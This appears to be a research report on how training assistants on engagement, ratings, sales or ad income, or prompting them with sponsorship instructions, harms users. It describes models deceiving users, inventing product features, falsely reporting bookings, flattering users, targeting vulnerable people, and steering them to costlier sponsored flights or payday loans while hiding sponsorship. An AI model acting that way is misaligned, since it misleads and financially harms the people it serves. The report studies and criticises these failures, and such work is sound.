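Some of the harm that engagement ranking does to users also hurts the company. Analysts at Meta ran an experiment in which a group of Facebook users received only a few notifications. Their use of Facebook dropped at first, which would normally have ended the experiment, but the analysts continued it for a year. According to their account in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use slowly recovered and ended up higher than among people who received the usual number of notifications. User satisfaction also rose.

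Instagram found that it was wasting notifications on people who open the app every day anyway, because a model that predicts who will click tends to select them. eBay made the same causal mistake with ads on its own name. Meta (2022) reported that when Instagram instead chose notifications by how much difference they would make, it sent far fewer and engagement did not decline.

Cunningham and colleagues collected similar results for the ranking itself. Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users. Removing the filters against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads had the largest effects. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than in a holdout group after three months. Companies usually decide whether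 to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, so an ordinary test would have favoured the clickbait in both cases.

Surveys can also improve the ranking, although the evidence comes mainly from the companies. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a short video matched their interests. When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. The higher ratings are unsurprising, since the model was trained to predict them. The increase in engagement is better evidence that people found the videos more worthwhile, although the reliability of engagement as a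 measure was already in doubt.

Other models that predict survey answers are much less accurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If the errors are normally distributed, ranking by such predictions would capture only a fifth of the gain from ranking by the real answers. Different wordings, such as "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", can also produce quite different answers.

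Several people who have worked at large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies already look well beyond engagement, because a platform needs healthy, content users to last. The long experiments partly support this argument, but they also show how easily a company can miss its own long-term interest. The main measure of success in these experiments is later use, and people can keep using a service that is bad for them.

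### Facebook users who never see ads

The strongest evidence that ads do little harm also comes from Facebook. Since 2013, the company has randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to a feed without ads, and they stay in that group for as long as they have an account. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to measure how much ads reduce Facebook's value to its users.

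In 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, some from a group that saw no ads and some from a group that saw the usual ads. Each person was offered a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted could receive real money, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate the payment that half of users would accept.

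That payment was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. Chance could easily have produced this difference of about 90 cents. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so ads changed behaviour without clearly changing how much people valued the service. Ads therefore look more harmful when judged only by time spent than when judged by the valuations.

The study could reliably detect a difference of $3.18 a month or more, which was also Facebook's average monthly income per user worldwide at the time. If ads made Facebook worth $2 a month less to each user, the study would more likely than not have missed the loss. Facebook earned about $16 per user per month in the United States and Canada, so a loss too small to detect could be large compared with its income per user in some countries and small in others. The survey would also have missed people who disliked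 ads enough to leave Facebook, though the researchers found little sign of this. Four of the seven authors were Meta employees, and a fifth was one during the research.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, found similar results outside Meta. They had 1,810 American users install a browser extension, which hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Over six weeks, these people spent only 6% more time on Facebook, and the payment they wanted for leaving it did not change. For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one chosen for somebody else, and in the long run they spent 13% less time on the site. People therefore seem to benefit from well-matched ads, as Sahni and Zhang found in web search.

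### Why both findings can hold

These results don't contradict each other, because the Facebook experiments compared feeds with and without ads, while Milli and colleagues excluded ads and compared two ways of choosing the remaining posts.

Suppose a feed chosen purely for users' benefit would be worth $40 a month to a typical person, engagement ranking lowers this to $32, and ads lower it by another dollar. The holdout experiment would compare $32 with $31 and find almost no harm. It would miss the $8 loss from engagement ranking, which affects both groups equally because people who never see ads still use a feed that Facebook designed to hold attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues make the same qualification when they call advertising an efficient source of revenue for a given quality of content.

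The $1 is trade-off loss and the $8 is proxy loss. Nobody has measured the proxy loss in money, and it could be much smaller than $8. Even if it is large, advertising is only partly responsible. A subscription platform would also want people to keep coming back, and it might use engagement to predict whether they would. Ads strengthen that motive because each extra hour of use brings in more income, whereas a subscriber pays the same however long they stay.

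Removing ads for everyone would also have effects that an experiment on a few users can't show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect some of these effects to count in favour of ads. They cite evidence that when digital ads became less effective, markets became more concentrated and product prices rose.

### From feeds to product advice

The holdout results apply most directly to labelled ads below an assistant's answer, because users can skip them like ads between posts. The results are much weaker evidence about a commission that changes the answer itself, which users can't skip.

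Facebook's experience is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's finding that ads had no effect on trust. Cunningham and colleagues report that even the 2018 overhaul of the News Feed barely changed users' satisfaction with it, in very large samples. Answers to broad questions about whether people are satisfied with Facebook, or think it cares about them, were often too noisy to guide decisions. If such a large change barely affects reported satisfaction, a steady trust score is weak evidence that recommendations have stayed the same.

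Engagement is probably a worse guide for product advice than for entertainment. An hour of watching videos may mean that someone enjoyed them, but a good assistant can find the right flight in one reply, while a bad one may need ten. An owner who rewarded longer conversations would repeat YouTube's early mistake with clicks. Sales are a flawed guide too, because they are rare. One entertainment platform that ranks for both engagement and revenue found that its revenue data were over 100 times sparser, according to a summary in ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*. With so little data, regressional Goodhart is likely to be worse for revenue than for engagement.

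Surveys are also likely to help less with shopping assistants than with feeds, because people can usually tell whether they want more videos like the one they just watched, but not always whether they overpaid. However, a shopping assistant's owner depends less on surveys, since prices and return policies are easier to check than enjoyment.

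## Experiments that train models on clicks, sales and ratings

If a company trains a shopping assistant on users' ratings and its recommendations get worse, even though no seller pays the company, the result is proxy loss. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to get higher ratings, more sales or more clicks, without telling them to favour any seller, and have looked for side effects.

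### A shopping adviser trained on ratings

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop selling ten kinds of product, such as televisions and laptops. In each scenario, a customer chooses among three items, each with a price and eight features. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wants to pay as little as possible. Only the chatbot can see the features, some of which are listed as "not specified".

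The training followed the usual method for chatbots, but a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. Each customer talked to two chatbots about the same kind of product and said which service was more satisfying. The researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 of these comparisons, then used it to train the chatbots with an algorithm called PPO. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

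Because the researchers knew every item's features, they could calculate a "true utility", which is close to what this report calls user value. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77. The researchers rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1, and got these results for Llama-2-7B:

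| Training algorithm | When customers gave feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their one requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. DPO, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, did somewhat less damage. The same pattern appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses.

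In one conversation, a customer asked the chatbot trained on immediate feedback for the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot's product list gave no resolution for the cheapest set, which was $1,010. The chatbot said the set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

### False claims without confusion

Training might simply have made the chatbots worse at reading the product list. The same group tested this explanation on the models it had already trained, so the results are a closer look at one experiment and not an independent replication. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature:

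| The cheapest item | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Has no information listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so these figures also show how often the chatbot was right when it said an item had the feature. It was right 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards, barely better than the 33% a customer would get by assuming every item had it.

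The researchers also asked the model the question about the feature in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each answer to estimate its belief. They concluded that the model's claims had come to depend much less on the facts, although the model had not become much more confused about them.

The group also counted subtler faults, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. Paltering became more common and more harmful after training. Replies containing it were associated with a 0.49 drop in the customer's utility before training and a 0.89 drop afterwards. These results are less secure than those for false claims, because human raters applying the same labels agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. The faults also increased much less, by 8% to 10%, in a broader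 set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant.

### Collecting ratings after the outcome is known

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the customer expects from the purchase, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Liang and colleagues therefore propose collecting the rating later. After the customer makes a choice, a language model simulates what happens next, and the customer learns whether the item meets the requirement before giving feedback. A false claim about resolution then lowers the rating. The chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome with a better description, because the simulation doesn't use the conversation.

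The simulation doesn't have to be very good to help. When the researchers replaced the large model with the chatbot's own small one, true utility after PPO training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

A further test with 200 people compared two versions of the Llama-3-8B chatbot, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Right after choosing a product, users gave the first version an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69, so a company comparing ratings at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference. After users found out whether they had bought what they needed, the first version's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Users regretted 64% of purchases made with the first version and 23% of those made with the second, judged by whether they chose to return the item.

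The participants were shopping for an assigned requirement rather than for themselves, and they read replies the chatbot had generated in advance. But they were real people, and most of those who bought on the first version's advice regretted the purchase.

Customers who rate a chatbot after using the product can still miss a bad recommendation. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, so the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so learning the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The user who never hears of the $420 flight is in the same position. The researchers also tried a fuller version of hindsight that reveals all the information about the options. A real shop could approximate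 this by comparing each purchase with what else was on sale that day.

Waiting for real outcomes would also delay useful ratings, by a month if a product's faults take that long to show, as product C's might. Fewer people would respond by then. Returns data would be easier to get because shops already collect it, but many people keep things they regret buying. Even with better ratings, any trade-off loss would remain.

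### Misleading only the users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only a few users are easy to fool, unlike in the simulated shop, where every customer was equally easy to fool. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback over several rounds.

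In the setting closest to shopping, the assistant tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, and the booking system returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

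The experiment with a vulnerable minority used conversations like those with a therapist. Most simulated users gave a thumbs-up for sound advice, while a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Short descriptions of the users hinted at which group they belonged to. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. The result held even when the descriptions did not say these users were gullible.

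An assistant that remembers past conversations has much more detailed descriptions of its users to work from, including signs of who compares prices and who doesn't. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The harm would also hardly show in company-wide averages. If bad advice lowered each targeted user's score by five points on a ten-point scale, the average would fall by 0.1.

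Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither fully worked. They mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it then talked users out of the trip more often, which is harder to detect.

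The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the simulated feedback in some of them was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can do, but not how often it would do it in a commercial product. However, the starting model had already had safety training, and a few rounds of training on the simulated feedback undid it in these settings.

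### The flattering GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

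An extra reward for user ratings can lead a model to favor flattery even if nobody decided to reward it. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but if the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the flattering answer wins by 10 to 9.5.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests found no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over such concerns even when the numbers looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake to too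 much focus on short-term feedback, as Liang and colleagues also do.

The episode is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment because the update combined several changes, including to ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also didn't involve products or ads. But the episode is an example of a large commercial developer making the mistake with real users, despite several layers of testing.

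OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full rollout, partly because users could see the flattery. A recommendation for an overpriced flight looks like any other, so the same error in shopping advice could last much longer.

### Training on sales

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. Each model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers said which they preferred. One method trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. A second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Throughout, the model had instructions to stay truthful.

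One pitch was for a watch case whose description didn't list its material. The original model's pitch didn't either, but after training with text feedback, the model wrote that the case was made of "soft and flexible silicone material".

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The second is a relative increase. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about three more in every thousand. In two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

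El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. With text feedback, the four results were:

| Model | Simulated customers | Wins against the original model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Biographies | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |
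| Qwen | Biographies | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |

The second row is the best evidence for the paper's claim, since each of the three checks found more misleading pitches after training than any of them had found before it. The last row is evidence against the claim, because Qwen gained the most sales with almost no increase in misleading pitches. Training on sales can therefore make a model less truthful, but most of the gain in sales in these experiments seems to have come from something other than misleading pitches, such as clearer or livelier writing.

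The effect is far smaller in El and Zou's experiment than in Liang and colleagues' shop, probably because the tasks differ. Customers in the shop asked about one decisive feature, and a false "yes" was often the easiest way to please them. A sales pitch can leave out an awkward feature and praise something else. El and Zou checked for false or misleading claims about the product, so they would not have counted a pitch that described the product accurately but persuaded someone to buy it when they didn't need it.

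Two studies found different effects of a financial motive on deception by models. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gains in bargaining where one side knew more than the other. Deception increased, although the training didn't reward it and penalised moving far from the original model's behaviour. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training models to favour the company did not significantly increase how often they deceived customers, while training them towards honesty significantly reduced it. The second study was small and trained only a few added weights. The training method alone can't explain why its result differs from the shopping experiment's, because Liang and colleagues used the same method.

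### Meta's trial with real clicks

Only one of these experiments used the behaviour of real customers on a large scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to reword advertisers' texts. The team collected past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which wording got more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly. AdLlama tended to write texts that were too long, much as in the hypothetical example of causal Goodhart, so the team had to add a penalty for length.

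For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated well-written ads. AdLlama raised the share of viewers who clicked by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 1% to 13% for the increase. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

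The researchers did not report whether the ads were accurate, whether people bought anything, or whether buyers were satisfied. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, and say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

More clicks don't guarantee more sales. Suppose 100,000 people see each version of an ad. The old wording gets 3,100 clicks, and 5% of the people who click buy, for 155 sales. The new wording gets 3,300 clicks, but if it attracts less interested people and only 4.5% of them buy, it produces about 149 sales. The reported rise in clicks would look the same if the new wording had helped more people find something they wanted. Sahni and Zhang's findings on web search make that quite possible.

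Advertisers in the trial saw each suggestion before it ran and could edit or reject it, and they are legally responsible for false claims in their ads. An assistant's answers normally lack this safeguard because they go straight to the user.

### Training on ad income

No published study appears to have trained a shopping adviser on ad income and then measured whether its users got good products. The nearest is *LLM-Auction* (2025), which trains a model to write answers with ads in them. The reward is:

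sum over ads of (bid × predicted chance of a click) − λ × (10 × number of ads² + 500 if the format is wrong)

The first part is expected ad income. The second part, weighted by λ, represents the user's experience but covers only clutter and formatting. The penalty is 10λ for the first ad, another 30λ for the second and another 50λ for the third. This discourages the model from using many ads but doesn't directly encourage it to choose good ones. An honest ad for a suitable hotel and a misleading ad for a poor one receive the same penalty, and the misleading ad scores higher if it attracts more clicks. The clicks came from a language model playing the user.

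The work published in 2026 mostly trains models for parts of the advertising system that don't advise people. *RELATE* (2026) rewards a model for ad text that leads to conversions, such as purchases, and *AdNanny* (2026) trains a model to improve the software that selects ads.

Other systems do operate inside conversations, but their developers train or test them on different signals. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) learned when to show an ad by training on 27,000 conversations that people had labelled according to whether an ad would help the user. This is a more promising target than income, but it doesn't measure whether the product is any good. *PILA* (2026) trains a model to rewrite answers so that they include ads, and reports better results for advertisers with no loss of user satisfaction. *AdSteer* (2026) measures user satisfaction by having a language model grade the answers for qualities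 such as accuracy and naturalness. But satisfaction with an answer can rise while customers buy the wrong product, as happened with televisions in Liang and colleagues' shop.

Their shop would be a good place to run the missing experiment. A researcher could attach a commission to some of the items, add it to the reward with different weights, and compare true utility at each weight. The result at a weight of zero would show how much utility is lost by training on a proxy, and any further fall at higher weights would show how much is lost by adding ad income.

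### How much depends on simulated users

The experiments with the shopping adviser, the booking assistant and the sales pitches all used language models to play people. Some evidence suggests that the models do this well. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shopping conversations, and in all ten the majority preferred the same chatbot as the simulated customer. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and ten matches out of ten are consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 75%. El and Zou found that people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had.

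Both checks test only whether people react to a text as the simulation does. Real shoppers can also look up a television's resolution, read reviews, or stop using a chatbot that misled them. El and Zou point out that real users may therefore punish invented claims, which would make training on their feedback safer. So the figure of −0.71 is probably too pessimistic for features that are easy to check. It may be more accurate for qualities that are harder to check, such as durability, or for advice that leaves out a cheaper option.

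The experiments also used small models that are now old, and most rewarded a single signal. Commercial developers combine many signals, including tests of accuracy, which should limit the damage as long as the other signals carry enough weight. Better training methods may increase the damage, however, since Williams and colleagues expect stronger optimisation to make manipulation more effective. They reason that the cause is faulty feedback rather than a weak algorithm.

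Simulated customers are a realistic test when people use AI agents to shop for them, as in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, because sellers then need to persuade a language model. A seller can practise on a copy of that model as often as it likes.

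## Tests of how models treat sponsored products

A company can get a model to favour its sponsors without further training by naming them in the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and counted how often each one put the company's income ahead of the user's interest.

These tests show how readily models obey a sponsorship instruction in the prompt. They don't show whether recommendations drift as a company optimises a mixed objective, because they involved no training. The harm they measure is trade-off loss, with the sponsorship instruction acting as the weight w.

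### Seven conflicts between user and company

Wu and colleagues list seven situations in which the user and the company want different things:

| Situation | What favours the company |
|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the expensive one |
| The user asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bringing up a sponsored alternative |
| The model describes both products | Lying or using flattering language |
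| The model recommends a sponsored product | Hiding the sponsorship |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hiding the flaw |
| The model could do the task itself | Sending the user to a sponsored service |
| The sponsored service would probably harm the user | Recommending it anyway |

The list draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described cooperative conversation as truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as it needs to be. Each behaviour on the right breaks at least one of these rules. Some of the behaviours also resemble practices that the FTC treats as deceptive, such as ranking products by payment without telling the reader.

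To test the first conflict, the researchers had each model act as the assistant on a flight booking website. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model saw two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but it typically cost more than twice as much, since the midpoints of these ranges are $1,350 and about $600.

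One version of the suggestion in the system prompt read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", and two other wordings gave similar results. The researchers drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

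### How often models recommended the expensive flight

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The last column below multiplies each rate by the typical price difference of $750, to show what the average user would overpay by following the advice:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | $620 |
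| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | $525 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | $375 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | $280 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | $210 |

Wu and colleagues don't report any trials without the sponsorship instruction, so the table lacks a baseline. But the instruction probably accounts for nearly all of these recommendations, since it is hard to see why a model would otherwise choose a similar flight for $750 more.

A model that obeys the instruction may not be at fault. A shop assistant will usually push a brand if the manager says to, and a business that pays for a model expects it to follow reasonable instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that people should hold websites accountable for their chatbots, and not only the companies that build the models. But the advice is worse than ordinary salesmanship, because the user in the test asked for a suggestion and had no way to know that a cheaper flight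 existed.

A website could try to protect its customers by telling the model to act only in their interest. The researchers tested this with the sponsorship instruction still in place. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often still in a substantial share of trials. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, with rates that often exceeded 90%. Claude 4.5 Opus, with reasoning off, became much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight even when the prompt told it to serve only the website. A company therefore can't assume that a protective instruction will work without testing it on the model it uses.

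### Richer users and longer reasoning

Each prompt included a detail about the user, such as whether they worked as a neurosurgeon or in a warehouse. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the apparently well-off users and 49% of the others. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap, recommending it to 97% of the first group and 35% of the second. Wu and colleagues give inconsistent figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but the pair that fits its overall average is 65% and 8%. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost identically.

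Some of this gap may come from the users' reasons for asking rather than their wealth. The well-off users wanted to attend a concert, visit friends or take a holiday, while the others had emergencies, such as a relative whose care had been cancelled. A model might steer people with leisure plans more readily than people in an emergency, whatever their income.

The surgeon gets nothing for the $750 either, though treating the surgeon differently makes some sense if wealth is the reason, since the money matters less to a surgeon. Wu and colleagues worry that users might pretend to be poorer to get honest advice.

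Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers asked models without this feature to reason step by step. Reasoning raised the rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users by 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for other users by 9 points, but that change could be due to chance. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception. With reasoning, it almost never recommended the sponsored flight to anyone. Its overall average was 28%, so its rate without reasoning must have been about 56%. The same model can look like one of the safest or like an ordinary one, depending on a setting that the user may not control.

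Larger and newer models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, they treated users worse. The companies have since released newer models, and each needs its own test because the mixed trend gives no basis for guessing how it behaves.

### A formula for the models' choices

Wu and colleagues also tried to measure how much weight each model gave to the user and to the company. In these trials the prompt stated the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the website's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They then defined:

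user's utility = value of the flight − price ÷ wealth

company's utility = basic profit + commission rate × price

This comparison assumes both flights have the same value and the same basic profit, so only price and commission matter. For a user with $5,000, paying $750 more is a loss of 750 ÷ 5,000 = 0.15. For a user with $50,000, it is 0.015. At a 10% commission, the company gains $135 from a $1,350 ticket.

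The formula for the model's choice adds these up:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (change in user's utility) + γ × (change in company's utility)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model recommends the flight to the chance that it doesn't. The researchers measured both changes in standard deviations to make β and γ comparable. The intercept α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight when both changes are average, and the paper reports it as a probability.

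For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, α was 33%, β was 0.81 and γ was 0.35. If the user's loss is one standard deviation above average, the chance of a sponsored recommendation falls from 33% to 18%. If the company's gain is one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to 41%. The ratio γ ÷ β, about 0.43, is the closest equivalent here to the weight w, although it compares standard deviations rather than dollars. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01, so the ratio is almost zero.

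Most models responded to the user's loss more consistently than to the company's gain. A model trying to earn money for its owner should choose the sponsored flight more often at a 20% commission than at 1%, so this looks more like following an instruction than calculating profit. Another possible reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that some models already chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

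The two amounts in the formula also explain little of the variation in most models' choices. Grok-3 without reasoning has a γ of 229, a sign that the estimate becomes unreliable when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

Two further tests involved users who were short of money. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When the user could afford neither, they did so 32% of the time on average. In that second test, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the expensive flight to 93% of the less privileged users, who would have gone further into debt by taking it.

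### Sponsored alternatives that nobody requested

In the next experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and if so, how it described it. The results below are for models with reasoning. In each cell, the first figure is for less privileged users and the second for well-off ones:

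| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably, if mentioned | Hid the sponsorship, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The figures here come from the paper's full table of results. The paper's text gives lower rates for how often Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the sponsored flight, 28% and 50%.

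Mentioning another flight does little harm by itself, and some customers would welcome it, but praising it is worse. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored flight should have looked better in at most half of the trials, even before counting its price. However, Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsored flight in nearly all of them.

The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops. The models left out the price in 21% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight, and older models such as GPT-3.5 accounted for most of these omissions. The models hid the sponsorship in 65% of cases. By contrast, the chatbots trained on customers' ratings learned to invent product features. A prompt that favours sponsors seems to produce fewer lies than omissions and flattering descriptions, which are harder for a user to catch.

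Claude 4.5 Opus had the best record on the first two measures and the worst on the third. The poor third result may be partly because the system prompt neither asked for disclosure nor forbade it. A real booking site could also label sponsored flights on the screen, which would make it less important for the model to disclose them.

### Study services and payday loans

The last two conflicts involved services. In one experiment, users asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt named three study services as sponsors. Every model tried to solve the problem every time, so none withheld help to create business for a sponsor. But Grok 4.1 Fast also added an advertisement in 47% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

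In the other test, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. The users needed money for things like rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin, and one had gambled away their savings. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. Every other model tested suggested them in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning did so in all of its replies.

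This result is more troubling than the flight results because the models' instructions are less of an excuse for it. The system prompt told the models to promote the sponsors only when they believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model that considered the loans harmful could have left them out and still followed the instruction exactly, as Claude did. A model may have judged that someone who needs insulin today is better off with an expensive loan than with none, but that defence is weaker for a student who wants a laptop.

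### Repeating the tests

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models, most of them small, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which the original study also tested. Its first results, based on the published description of the experiments, differed greatly from the original ones for three reasons unrelated to how the models treat users.

The first fault was in the judge, a language model that reads each reply and records which flight it recommends. Maier and colleagues had limited the judge to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A judge that reasons before answering used all its tokens on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as unclear. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, but rose to 65% when the same judge was given a larger limit.

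The second fault affected some of the tested models, which returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning. The software read the usual field, which was empty, and stored a blank reply.

The third fault let the judge see the tested model's private reasoning, which often repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. The judge took this as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%. The team had expected about 96% from the original results.

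Any of these faults could have led an honest researcher to report that assistants hardly ever favour sponsors or nearly always disclose them. A company auditing its own assistant could make the same mistakes, and it would have little reason to look for errors in a result it liked.

The choice of judge affects the results even when the software works. For the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, while GPT-4o mini counted 71%. The results differed even more for hidden sponsorship, which GPT-4o found in 33% of replies and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in only 5%. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge in their experiment on unrequested alternatives, so their figures for hidden sponsorship are less reliable than those for whether a model mentioned the sponsored flight.

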